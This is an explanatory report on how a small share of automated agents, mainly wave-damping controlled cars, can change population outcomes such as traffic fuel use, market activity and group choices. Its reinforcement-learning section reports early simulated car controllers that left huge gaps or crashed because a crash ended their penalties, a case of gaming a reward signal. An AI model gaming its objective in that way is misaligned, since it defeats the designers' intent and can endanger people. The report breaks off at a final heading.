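# How a small share of automated agents can change the behaviour of a human population

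## What it means for a small share of agents to steer a population

Automated agents are machines or programs that act among people without moment-to-moment human direction. Examples are a car that sets its own speed, a program that buys and sells shares, an account that posts messages, and software that orders a news feed. A few such agents can sometimes change how a much larger group of people drives, trades, coordinates or forms opinions, including people who never deal with an agent directly. Engineers, economists, biologists and sociologists have studied versions of this effect, usually under different names. Mathematicians call the deliberate version "sparse control", which means controlling a large group through a few of its members. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) reviews work on sparse control in traffic, crowds, animal groups and opinions.

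A *population-level outcome* is a quantity that describes the whole group, such as the total fuel that a line of cars burns, a market price, or the proportion of people who hold a view. Agents *steer* a population when they change such an outcome in a predictable direction, compared with what would have happened without them, at least partly by changing other people's behaviour. Steering can be unintentional. For example, a carmaker that tunes a driving system for comfort may also steer the traffic behind its cars. The agents' *share* is the fraction of the population that they make up.

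### Roads, markets and platforms

Road traffic is the simplest case. A controlled vehicle is a car in which software or a trained driver follows a policy for speed or route that is meant to affect the traffic around it. Each driver reacts to the car in front, so a change in one car's speed passes backwards along the lane. In dense traffic, small variations in speed can grow into stop-and-go waves, even without an accident or bottleneck. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) reports that one controlled car smoothed such waves on a circular track with more than 20 cars. For real roads, Piccoli argues that a useful strategy should work when controlled vehicles make up 2% to 5% of traffic.

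In financial markets, the agents are trading programs, and the outcomes are prices and liquidity, which is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Traders rarely meet, but they influence one another because every order changes the price and the queue of standing offers. High-frequency trading firms, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and holds positions only briefly, take part in a large fraction of trading. They drew wide attention after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

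Online platforms have two kinds of automated agent. A bot posts or plays alongside people. A recommender system posts nothing but reaches the whole audience by selecting and ordering what each user sees. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, count both among the artificial agents whose effects can spread beyond direct encounters with people. The idea of a share is hard to apply to a recommender, because it is one system among millions of users but may choose nearly everything they see. To measure its influence, researchers change the feed for some users and compare them with others.

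### Share and leverage

In financial markets, as in recommender systems, a group's share of participants can differ greatly from its share of activity. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses transaction records for every account that traded a leading US stock-index futures contract in early May 2010. On an average day from 3 to 5 May, 11,875 accounts traded. Fifteen of them, which the researchers classed as high-frequency traders, were about 0.13% of participants but made 32.56% of the trades and 34.22% of the volume. Another 6,065 small accounts were more than half of the participants but produced 0.5% of the volume. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they answer different questions, so anyone making a claim about "a few agents" has to specify which one they are using.

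*Leverage* is the proportional change in the population-level outcome divided by the agents' share of the population. This report uses it to compare roads with markets and platforms, but researchers in those fields do not normally report it. In a hypothetical group of 100 members who all burn the same amount of fuel, five are automated. If those five adopt a new policy and the group's total falls by 30%, leverage is 30% divided by 5%, or 6. If the five had stopped burning fuel without affecting anyone else, the total would have fallen by only 5%, a leverage of 1. At least 25 percentage points of the cut must have come from the other 95 members, who reduced their own use by an average of at least 26%.

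The ceiling of 1 holds only for reductions, since an agent could multiply its own fuel use by ten, and only if every member contributes equally to begin with. Where contributions are very unequal, as in the futures market, leverage depends mostly on how the agents' share is measured. If the fifteen accounts changed some market outcome by 10%, their leverage would be about 79 based on their share of accounts and about 0.3 based on their share of volume.

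### Effects that resemble steering

If a delivery company replaces 5% of a city's vans with electric ones, the city's fuel use falls predictably and perhaps permanently, but nobody else drives differently. The saving may be well worth having, but it comes entirely from the replaced vans and cannot exceed the fuel they were burning. To check whether agents have also changed human behaviour, researchers can leave the agents out and measure the outcome among the people alone.

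Other people's behaviour may also change only briefly. When a driver brakes for a bird, the next three drivers may brake too, but the gaps between cars absorb the delay and a minute later the traffic flows as before. An automated car can cause the same kind of disturbance without steering the traffic. An effect that disappears when the agents stop acting can still be steering, but one that fades while they continue probably isn't. A measurement taken in the first few seconds is too early to distinguish them.

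Correlation is the hardest thing to tell apart from steering. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency accounts tended to add to their holdings in the same seconds in which prices rose. They drew no causal conclusion from this baseline pattern, because prices and holdings determine each other. Sorting causes a similar problem in social data. *The Social Multiplier* (Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman, 2002) gives the example of well-schooled parents who live near one another. Their children do well at school, and some of what looks like the effect of a child's own parents may be the effect of successful classmates. Sorting can also look like influence when people in the same place share some unmeasured trait. Random assignment removes the problem, so the paper studies roommates whom Dartmouth College had placed together at random. It finds that roommates had a weak influence on academic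 achievement and a strong influence on which social groups students joined. Bots and trading programs are seldom distributed at random. They go where activity is already high, so their presence will often coincide with unusual outcomes they did not cause.

### Feedback, equilibrium and thresholds

Leverage above 1 requires a process that carries the agents' influence to everyone else. The usual one is *feedback*, in which what people do changes the situation, and the changed situation affects what they do next. Feedback can shrink a disturbance or enlarge it. An *equilibrium* is a state in which nobody has reason to act differently given what the others are doing, so the group stays where it is. On an escalator, everyone standing on the right is one equilibrium and everyone standing on the left is another. An equilibrium is *stable* if the group returns to it after a small push, as a marble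 returns to the bottom of a bowl. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also in equilibrium, but an unstable one, because a small push makes it roll off.

Glaeser and colleagues model the simplest kind of feedback, in which each person's action depends partly on personal circumstances and partly on the average action of the others. If a person moves by a fraction *x* of any change in that average, a first response of size 1 leads to a second of size *x*, a third of size *x* squared, and so on. In a large group the sum approaches 1/(1 − *x*), which they call the social multiplier. It is 1.5 when *x* is a third, 2 when *x* is a half and 10 when *x* is 0.9, and it grows without limit as *x* approaches 1. A system near this limit is close to instability and responds strongly to a few agents, because each round of reaction is almost as large as the one before and the disturbance fades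 slowly.

The same arithmetic applies to the invented group of 100. If the five agents hold their fuel use at zero whatever the others do, and the remaining 95 follow the average, the total falls by roughly 5% divided by (1 − 0.95*x*). That is 5% with no feedback and 9.5% when *x* is 0.5. Reaching the 30% of the example requires an *x* of about 0.88, which is a great deal of imitation. Glaeser and colleagues estimated multipliers of 1.4 for Dartmouth students in groups of eight and 2.2 in groups of 28. They also obtained 8.2 for crime across the whole United States, but said that they did not necessarily believe the level of influence this implied. The leverage of 6 needed for a 30% fall is therefore possible in principle, but ordinary social influence may not be strong enough to produce it.

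Many groups do not respond in proportion to the share of agents in them. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person joins in. In its example, 100 people are in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first breaks a window, which brings in the second, which brings in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. In general, the proportion taking part at the next step equals the proportion whose thresholds are met by the current turnout, so turnout stops changing once it equals that proportion.

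An automated agent that joins as soon as one other person does would set off all 100 people in the stalled crowd. In the original crowd, the same agent would change nobody's behaviour, since everyone was going to riot anyway. Its share is about 1% in both cases. An agent's leverage therefore depends on the particular population and moment, and a figure from one crowd may be of little use in predicting the next.

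A real crowd is probably less sensitive to small changes than Granovetter's. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated people who acted with a little randomness, sometimes joining before their threshold was reached or holding back after it had passed. This made the crowd more predictable, because people who joined by chance filled the gaps where a strictly rule-bound cascade would stall. Randomness could also start a cascade without an instigator. One missing or added agent may therefore matter less than Granovetter's example suggests, and a sudden mass movement in the presence of agents might have happened even without them.

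A minority can steer a group that has two stable equilibria by removing one of them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) shows this in a model where most agents lean towards the majority view and a few stubborn ones never change theirs. When there are very few stubborn agents, the rest can settle on either of two opinions. As the number of stubborn agents grows, the equilibrium opposed to them and the unstable point between the two equilibria move closer together. When these two points meet, the opposing equilibrium disappears and the whole group adopts the stubborn agents' opinion. Adding one more stubborn agent can therefore tip the whole group if their number is just below this threshold, but has almost no effect if it is far below. *Indirect tipping* (2026) uses the term *critical mass* for the smallest fraction that can overturn an equilibrium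 in this way. Both papers study populations of AI agents, and Yasseri and colleagues caution that results from such populations suggest mechanisms but do not establish what happens when people are included.

Strong feedback can work against whoever is trying to steer. In one family of opinion models that Piccoli reviews, members influence each other more strongly as their views converge. If that influence grows fast enough, a group already close to consensus will reach it whatever a controller of limited strength does. A few agents have their best chance of steering a population when it is near the boundary between two outcomes, and a poor chance when it is far from that boundary.

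### Fish, bees and robot cockroaches

Biologists developed an early exact model of how a minority can guide a group. In *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move* (2005), Couzin, Krause and colleagues simulated groups in which every individual kept a minimum distance from its neighbours and otherwise moved towards them and lined up with them. A few individuals also had a preferred direction, such as the way to food. The rest had no preference and could not tell who was informed. The group still went the right way, and larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed individuals to achieve a given accuracy. The paper cites honeybee swarms, in which about 5% of the bees can guide the others to a new nest.

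In the simulation, when the five informed individuals in a group of 50 gave more weight to their preferred direction, the group became more accurate but also more likely to break apart, so informed individuals who pulled too hard lost their followers. When six individuals in a group of 100 favoured one direction and five favoured another, the whole group took the direction of the six if the two directions differed enough.

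*Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices* (Halloy, Sempo and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which robots influenced where groups of cockroaches rested. Cockroaches prefer dark shelters and stay longer in a shelter that others occupy, so a group offered two shelters usually gathers under one. The researchers built small robots, wrapped them in paper carrying cockroach scent, and programmed them to stay longer in company too, but to prefer the lighter shelter. Groups of 16 cockroaches that settled on a shelter chose the lighter one 27% of the time. Groups of 12 cockroaches and four robots chose it in 61% of trials. The robots made that choice more likely but did not guarantee it, so their influence could be seen only over many trials. In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark shelter, because the robots also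 responded to company.

The robots made up 25% of the group, which is not a very small share. Choices of the lighter shelter rose by 126%, a leverage of about 5. Choices of the darker one fell from 73% to 39%, a drop of 47% and a leverage of about 1.9. Both leverage figures come from the same trials, so anyone reporting leverage for a choice between two options has to say which option they counted.

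## How one controlled car can smooth the traffic behind it

A controlled car smooths traffic by *damping*, which means it passes on less of a speed disturbance than it receives from the car in front. The drivers behind it then have less to react to. Damping only matters if human drivers would otherwise make the disturbance bigger, which they do in dense traffic, even when nothing is blocking the road.

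### Jams without an obstacle

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues published an experiment in which 22 cars followed one another round a single-lane circle 230 metres long. A jam formed even though the circle had no junctions or merging lanes. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) attributes the jam to drivers who amplified small variations in the speed of the car ahead.

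When a car slows slightly, the driver behind takes a moment to react. By then the gap has shrunk, and to restore it the driver has to brake harder than the car in front did. The next driver faces a sharper slowdown and brakes harder still, until some way back a car stops altogether. Cars leave the jam at its front and join it at its rear, so the jam travels backwards along the road while the cars in it move forwards. Such a stop-and-go wave needs dense traffic, because drivers with plenty of room can let a small slowdown shrink the gap without reacting.

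### Multiplying the gains

A line of vehicles is *string stable* if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car. To test for this, engineers can imagine the first car's speed rising and falling regularly around an average, then divide the size of each follower's speed swing by that of the car ahead. The result is the follower's *gain*. If the car ahead varies by 1 metre per second either side of the average and the follower by 1.02, the follower's gain is 1.02.

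Gains multiply along the line of cars. A driver would find a gain of 1.02 hard to notice, but after 100 such drivers the swing in speed is 7.2 times its original size, and after 200 it is 52 times. A variation of 0.1 metres per second, which nobody would feel, has by then grown to more than 5 metres per second, enough to bring slow traffic to a halt.

If one controlled car with a gain of 0.5 drives in front of *n* of these drivers, the group passes on 0.5 × 1.02ⁿ of the disturbance that reaches it. The disturbance shrinks from group to group as long as that product is below 1, which requires *n* to be less than ln(1/0.5) ÷ ln(1.02), or about 35. One controlled car can therefore offset 35 human drivers, so a share of one car in 36, or 2.8%, is just about enough.

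Both gains are invented, and the required share of controlled cars is sensitive to them. If each human driver passes on 1.05 times the swing in speed instead of 1.02 times, the share rises to one car in 15, and at 1.10 it is one in 8. If the controlled car had a gain of 0.25 and people stayed at 1.02, one car in 71 would be enough. The condition also covers only the swing that leaves the back of each group. Within the group, the swing drops to half at the controlled car and climbs back to nearly its original size by the 35th driver. The average driver experiences about 73% of the original swing, so the ride is better but still not smooth.

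The calculation treats a disturbance as a single regular rhythm. Real traffic contains many rhythms at once, and a car may damp slow swings while amplifying quick ones, so a proper test of string stability has to cover the whole range. The calculation is also linear, so it assumes that a swing twice as large produces a reaction twice as large. That assumption fails once cars have stopped, because they can't go any slower. Drivers also differ, and on a motorway they change lanes, which adds new disturbances and alters who is following whom.

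Damping also requires space. If the car ahead drops 4 metres per second below the average speed for ten seconds, a controlled car that carries on at the average speed gets 40 metres closer to it, so it needs at least 40 metres of spare gap. On a single-lane track no other driver can move into that gap, but on a motorway one may well do so.

### Two rules for holding a steady speed

Stern and colleagues used a controlled car to smooth the waves on a circular track. They based its rules on the observation that a car travelling steadily at the average speed of the traffic covers the same distance in the same time as one that repeatedly speeds up and brakes. They tried two ways of turning this into instructions for the car.

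The first rule, FollowerStopper, uses a target speed that someone outside the car chooses. The car drives at that speed whenever the gap to the car ahead allows, and never faster. When the car ahead pulls away, the controlled car lets the gap grow instead of accelerating to catch up as an ordinary driver would, so it has extra room when the car ahead brakes again.

To decide when the gap is too small, the rule compares it with three boundaries. When the car is not closing on the one ahead, these lie at 4.5, 5.25 and 6 metres:

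- Beyond the outer boundary, the command is the target speed.
- Between the outer and middle boundaries, the command slides from the target speed down to the speed of the car ahead (or stays at the target, if that is lower).
- Between the middle and inner boundaries, it slides from there down to zero.
- Inside the inner boundary, the command is to stop.

If the car is closing on the one ahead, each boundary moves outwards by the square of the closing speed divided by 2*d*. This is the distance a car needs to lose that much speed when braking at a rate of *d*. The researchers set *d* at 1.5 metres per second squared for the inner boundary, 1.0 for the middle and 0.5 for the outer. At a closing speed of 3 metres per second, the boundaries move out to 7.5, 9.75 and 15 metres, so a car that is catching up quickly starts to slow early and gently.

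FollowerStopper depends on somebody supplying a good target speed. The second rule works one out for itself. It is a form of *proportional-integral controller*, a common industrial device that corrects a quantity according to both its present error and the error that has built up over time. The rule has three steps:

1. The car averages its own speed over the past 38 seconds, roughly one lap, and takes this as an estimate of the traffic's average speed.
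2. It adds an allowance for catching up, which is zero at gaps of 7 metres or less and rises evenly to 1 metre per second at 30 metres. The total is the target speed.
3. It blends the target with the speed of the car ahead and with its own previous command. At or below a safety distance of at least 4 metres, it simply copies the speed of the car ahead. From 2 metres beyond that distance, the new command is half target and half previous command, so the speed changes gradually.

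### Three runs on a circular track

Stern and colleagues used a circle 260 metres round, slightly larger than Sugiyama's because American cars are longer. The other drivers were University of Arizona employees with no special training. The researchers told them to drive as if in rush-hour traffic and to emphasise catching up whenever a gap opened. One car could switch to a wave-damping policy, with a person at the steering wheel throughout. In each run, everybody first drove normally until a wave appeared, and the researchers let it persist for at least 45 seconds before intervening.

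The table compares the first interval that had a wave with the best interval under control. A braking event is a deceleration sharper than a threshold the researchers derived from the period with waves.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| Speed policy | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Proportional-integral controller |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 to 14.1 (−42.5%) | 21.8 to 17.0 (−22.1%) | 29.0 to 20.9 (−28.1%) |
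| Standard deviation of speed (m/s) | 3.31 to 0.64 | 2.36 to 1.19 | 3.85 to 1.74 |
| Braking events per vehicle-km | 8.58 to 0.12 | 9.50 to 2.27 | 9.66 to 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 to 2,085 (+14.1%) | 1,828 to 2,008 (+9.8%) | 1,755 to 1,711 (−2.5%) |

In run A the researchers raised the controlled car's target speed in steps. At 6.5 metres per second the wave weakened but survived. At 7.5 it had almost gone, the controlled car was moving at nearly the same speed as everyone else, and fuel use was 14.1 litres per 100 km. Raising the target to 8.0 lost much of this benefit, because the traffic as a whole could not go that fast. The controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and having to slow down, and a wave came back. Fuel use rose to 17.7 litres, still well below the uncontrolled level. Returning to 7.5 calmed the traffic again, but fuel use averaged 16.7 litres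 over the next 48 seconds.

In Run B, a trained driver without automation tried to hold 14 miles per hour, and later 16, slowing down only when safety required it. Fuel use fell by 22%. The benefit therefore comes from driving steadily, which a person can do. FollowerStopper achieved a larger reduction, but each method was tested only once and their target speeds differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was due to the software.

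Run B also had the clearest reversal. When the trained driver went back to closing gaps like everyone else, fuel use returned to 21.6 litres and braking to 9.43 events per vehicle-kilometre, almost exactly their earlier levels. The wave also reappeared in run A after the software was turned off, but fuel use then averaged only 17.4 litres, probably because the wave took time to build. Compared with that average, the best interval of run A saved 19%, less than half the headline saving.

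The results were least clear-cut in run C, which used a proportional-integral controller. A second wave formed while the controller was active, and the controller damped that one as well. Traffic flowed slightly less freely than before, and fuel use stayed above the 17.7 litres of the calm period before the first wave. Stern and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the controller having only the information that the car itself could measure.

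In run A the controlled car was one of 21, a share of 4.76%. Dividing the 42.5% cut in fuel use by that share gives a leverage of about 9. The same calculation gives 4.6 for run B and 6.2 for run C. One car uses only about 5% of the fuel used by all 21, so nearly all of the saving came from the drivers of the ordinary cars, whose instructions had not changed.

A leverage of 9 is probably near the top of what to expect. It comes from the best 55 seconds of one run. The instruction to close gaps kept the other drivers from smoothing the waves themselves, which isolates the controlled car's effect, but it may also have produced stronger waves than more relaxed drivers would. The circular track also made it easier for the controlled car to smooth traffic, because the traffic behind it is also the traffic ahead of it, and every disturbance has to pass the car again on each lap, where the car can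 damp it further.

On an open road, a disturbance passes each car once. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) points out that a car responding only to vehicles ahead affects the traffic behind it but gets no feedback about what that traffic is doing. The paper proposes that connected cars also respond to the vehicles behind them, which would restore some of the feedback that cars get on a circular road, where disturbances travel around and return to them.

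### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022 the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and industry partners, tested the idea on a real motorway. It put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* introduces the papers on the experiment that the journal *IEEE Control Systems* published in 2025.

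Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, expected 1% to 3% of cars to be controlled, which meant 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around each one. The one car in 36 of the worked example is towards the upper end of that range. At one car in 100, the controlled car would have to damp disturbances much more strongly. Ninety-nine drivers with a gain of 1.02 enlarge a disturbance about sevenfold, so the controlled car would have to pass on less than 14% of what it received. If it passed on more, traffic would be smoother for some distance behind each controlled car and then deteriorate before the next one.

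Getting even that many cars into the traffic was difficult. The first plan was to send all 100 round a single loop. Ameli and colleagues calculated that this would send about 176 more vehicles an hour to a traffic light where 355 an hour were already turning left. The queue might have backed up onto the motorway, so they divided the cars between two overlapping loops. The cars kept to three of the lanes and did not change lanes in the test area.

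Along 4.2 miles of the road, 276 cameras on tall poles recorded every vehicle, so the researchers could measure what happened to ordinary drivers as well as to their own cars. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the controlled cars accounted for about 1% of the recorded positions over the whole week and in both directions. That average includes quiet periods, and the share was higher at the busiest times.

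### Training a car to save other people's fuel

Most of the fleet used a controller that Jang and colleagues trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions in a simulation and gradually adopts those that earn a higher score. The lead car in the simulation replayed the recorded speed of a real car on Interstate 24. The controlled car and a line of simulated human drivers followed it, and the researchers modelled these drivers to amplify waves.

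The controlled car's behaviour depended heavily on how it was scored. Early versions were rewarded for saving their own fuel and driving gently. Some learned to leave enormous gaps, and some crashed, because a crash ended the penalties. Even when the car saved fuel for itself, the traffic as a whole used no less. The third version's score also counted the fuel used by the 24 human drivers behind it, and overall fuel economy in the simulation improved by about 20%. That version also had more information and a longer period to learn over, so the new score may not account for all of the improvement.

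The controller used on the road had less control over the car than those in the early simulations. Software could set the acceleration directly on only a few of the cars. On the others, it could change only the speed and gap settings of the adaptive cruise control (ACC), the commercial system that keeps a set gap to the car ahead. The gap could be roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The researchers also removed the distance to the car ahead from the controller's inputs so that it would work on as many cars as possible, although the cruise control itself still used that distance. A central *speed planner* partly compensated by sending each car a target speed based on traffic conditions further along the road.

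In simulations where 4% of cars were controlled, the fuel savings depended heavily on traffic conditions. The controller that Jang and colleagues deployed cut fuel use by about 3% at a bottleneck and by 17% to 23% when a sharp wave came through. It made no difference in free-flowing traffic because there were no waves to damp. On one congested stretch of recorded Interstate 24 traffic, fuel economy rose by 9.1%.

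In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) simulated a related controller that could set acceleration directly. They tested it on six recorded journeys, with and without lane changes. The table gives the rise in miles per gallon across all 200 simulated vehicles for the journey with the fewest waves and the two with the largest gains.

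| Journey | 4% share, no lane changes | 4% share, lane changes | 10% share, no lane changes | 10% share, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.4% |
| 5 | 17.1% | 8.4% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| 6 (many stop-and-go waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 29.0% | 18.6% |

Lane changes halved the benefit on journey 5 at the lower share, because drivers moved into the gaps that the controlled cars had opened. On the first journey, however, results were slightly better with lane changes. The controlled cars also reduced road capacity. On journey 6, with a 4% share and lane changes, 5% fewer vehicles got through. Removing the information from further along the road reduced the gain on journey 6 only from 20.0% to 16.9%.

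Raising the share of controlled cars from 4% to 10% also improved fuel economy much less than proportionally. On journey 6 with lane changes, the rise in miles per gallon corresponds to a 13% cut in fuel at the lower share and 16% at the higher one, so leverage falls from 3.3 to 1.6. The first few controlled cars account for most of the saving because they leave less of a wave for later ones to remove. Both leverage figures are well below the 9 from the circular track, and both come from simulations in which the researchers gave the drivers a tendency to amplify waves.

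### What the cameras recorded

On a real road, Jang and colleagues could not observe the same morning without the controlled cars. They thought traffic varied too much from day to day for a comparison between days to give a reliable energy figure. Instead, they used data from 7 to 9 am on the Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, and grouped ordinary vehicles into 50-metre bands by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car. Each band contained over 2.5 million data points.

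Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed than vehicles further back, and their estimated fuel consumption was lower. In slower traffic on the Friday, the researchers' measure of scatter in speeds and accelerations was 29% smaller for vehicles within 300 metres of a controlled car than for those between 300 and 600 metres behind.

Damping would produce this pattern, but it is weak evidence for a fuel saving. The cameras could not measure fuel, so the researchers estimated the rate at which each vehicle was burning it at each instant, using the vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and the slope of the road. More importantly, vehicles near a controlled car were also travelling more slowly, which the researchers expected because a controlled car opens a gap by holding back. A slower car can burn less fuel per second but take longer to cover each kilometre, so a lower rate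 near the controlled cars doesn't establish that anyone used less fuel over a whole trip.

The controlled cars were not randomly positioned either. If they were active where traffic was already slow and even, the vehicles behind them would drive more smoothly regardless of the software. Having many data points doesn't correct for this, and many of them come from the same vehicles in the same waves.

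The equipment also changed during the week. The speed planner's server was offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day when all 100 cars ran with that fault repaired, so the three-day averages combine results from a working system and a partly broken one. If the controller does smooth traffic, these faults probably made its effect look smaller. Jang and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say further analysis could change their conclusions.

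### One car and one wave

Hayat and colleagues studied a single car in much more detail. On the Wednesday of the test, between 8:10 and 8:50 am, they ran their own controller on a Toyota RAV4 in the third of four lanes. At every moment the software calculated three accelerations and used the lowest. The first kept the car slow enough to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as it could. The second moved the car's speed towards a target, which came from the speed planner or, if that was unavailable, mainly from the recent average speed of the vehicle ahead. The third was based on a prediction of what the vehicle ahead would do next. If that vehicle was slowing, for example, the software calculated the lightest braking that would avoid a collision if it kept slowing to a stop.

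As the controlled car passed through one stop-and-go wave, it held a steady speed while the vehicles ahead stopped and started, and the vehicles behind it held a steady speed too. Eventually it caught up with the slowest part of the jam and had to slow down. In the leftmost lane, which had no controlled car, the wave travelled through the whole stretch of road.

Speed variance was 19.6 m²/s² among vehicles up to 1,400 metres in front of the car and 52% lower, at 9.4, among those up to 400 metres behind. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the 52% overstates how much steadier the speeds were. The standard deviation, the measure Stern and colleagues reported, was 31% lower behind the car, at 3.1 metres per second compared with 4.4 in front. In the three runs on the circular track, it fell by 50% to 81%.

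The improvement also faded with distance behind the controlled car. Each row of the table covers all the traffic from that car back to the distance given, and the columns compare this traffic with different stretches ahead of the car.

| Traffic behind the car | Change in speed variance, compared with 1,400 m in front | Change in speed variance, compared with 200 m in front |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% | −74% |
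| Up to 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

Oscillations began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car. Over equal stretches of 1,400 metres in front and behind, there was no benefit. Since the stretch behind includes the calm first 600 metres, traffic towards its far end must have been considerably rougher than the traffic in front. The paper's introduction applies its 50% figure to 1.4 kilometres of traffic behind the car, but these measurements support it only up to about 600 metres. The return of the waves is expected if gains multiply, because the car reduces the disturbance once and every driver behind it then enlarges what is left.

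The size of the effect depends on which stretch of traffic in front of the car is used for comparison. In the second column of results, which uses only the nearest 200 metres, the same 1,400 metres behind the car appears 34% smoother. Neither stretch shows exactly what would have happened without the car, because a wave changes as it moves back through traffic. The figures understate the car's effect if the wave was still growing, since the vehicles behind would otherwise have met a larger wave than those in front did, and overstate it if the wave was already dying out.

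Hayat and colleagues used the leftmost lane, two lanes away, for comparison to limit any spillover from the controlled car. But more than 80 other cars were running the reinforcement-learning controller on the same road that morning, so controlled cars may have influenced the comparison traffic too, a form of what experimenters call interference.

The test also showed how a controlled car could become an obstacle. The car's sensor sometimes failed to detect the vehicle ahead. If the software kept using that vehicle's last known speed, it could underestimate how fast traffic was moving and keep the car slow. The car would then stay too far back for the sensor to detect the vehicle again. Hayat and colleagues programmed the software to steadily increase the assumed gap while the signal was missing, so that the car would speed up and close the distance.

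The single-car result is good evidence that a controlled car can absorb most of a wave locally in real, multi-lane traffic. But it comes from one run through one wave, without random assignment, so it can't establish how often this happens or whether 100 such cars improve traffic on the road as a whole. Switching the controllers on and off at random times over many mornings would provide the comparison that both highway studies lack.

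## How automated cars can make traffic less stable

Many automated cars already on the road *amplify* speed disturbances instead of damping them, so their speed changes by more than that of the car ahead. Automated cars can also disrupt traffic through *correlated behaviour*, in which many of them do the same thing at once because they run the same software or depend on the same service. Amplification only affects cars that follow one another, but correlated behaviour can stop robotaxis on opposite sides of a city in the same minute. A better rule for following the car ahead would reduce amplification but would not prevent a whole fleet from stopping at once.

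### Seven cruise control systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested the ACC in seven 2018 models from two manufacturers. In each test, one car drove a set pattern of speeds and the test car followed it under ACC. The researchers could not inspect the manufacturers' code, so they used more than 1,200 miles of driving to fit a simple model of each system:

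acceleration = *k*₁ × (gap − target gap) + *k*₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

The target gap is a standstill distance plus the distance the car covers in *T* seconds, so it grows with speed. The model also includes a sensing delay of up to about a second.

*Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) gives the stability condition for this rule without the delay. This condition simplifies to *T* × (*k*₂ + *k*₁*T*/2) ≥ 1. If *k*₂ is small, the car matches the speed of the car ahead too slowly and then has to brake harder to restore its gap, much as a human driver does after reacting late. A larger *T* leaves more room to slow down gently.

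With the fitted values, the seven models have scores between about 0.15 and 0.45, far below 1, and the delay generally makes the instability worse. All seven were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. One, a full-size sedan, would need a *T* of about 2.5 seconds to reach 1, compared with 0.8 at its shortest setting. That would roughly halve the number of cars a lane could carry at 50 mph. A larger *k*₂ would also raise the score to 1, but would probably make the ride less comfortable.

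The researchers then lined up seven of these sedans, all at the shortest setting, behind a lead car travelling at 50 mph. The lead car braked to 44 mph, and each follower slowed more than the one in front. The seventh fell to 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, and the driver had to take over. The 6 mph drop had grown to 25 mph over seven cars. If each car multiplied the disturbance by the same gain *g*, then *g*⁷ = 25/6, so *g* is about 1.23. The true figure may be higher, because the ACC switched off while the last car was still slowing.

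The fitted model understated the problem, predicting a drop of only 21 mph, a gain of 1.20 per car. But this was a single test of one car model at its worst setting, and in simulation the same sedan amplified the disturbance much more slowly at its longest gap. The seven car models also differed a great deal. In simulations of the worst one, any line of more than four cars ended with a car running out of gap or dropping below its minimum speed. With the best one, lines of up to 15 cars avoided both problems.

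### Disturbances that shrink before they grow

A string-unstable system amplifies only some swings in speed. The earlier paper by Gunter and colleagues studied a 2015 luxury electric car whose ACC was also unstable at both gap settings. At the shortest gap, it amplified swings that took more than about 18 seconds from one peak to the next, and damped quicker ones. At the longest gap, it amplified only swings longer than about 53 seconds, by at most 4.5% per car.

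The researchers simulated lines of these cars, set to the longest gap, behind a lead car that braked suddenly. The disturbance shrank along a line of 15 cars, but in lines of more than about 30 it eventually began to grow again. A sudden slowdown combines quick and slow swings in speed. The quick ones fade within a few cars, while the slow ones start small and become noticeable only after dozens of cars. An unstable system may therefore provide some benefit in short lines, and it can look stable when tested on one.

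ACC systems also vary with the type of car. *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* (Geffen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared electric and combustion cars following another car under ACC in European road tests. The electric cars held steadier speeds, and emissions for a line of cars were up to 26.2% lower. Both groups used ACC, so the comparison doesn't show whether either did better than a human driver.

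### How many such cars it takes

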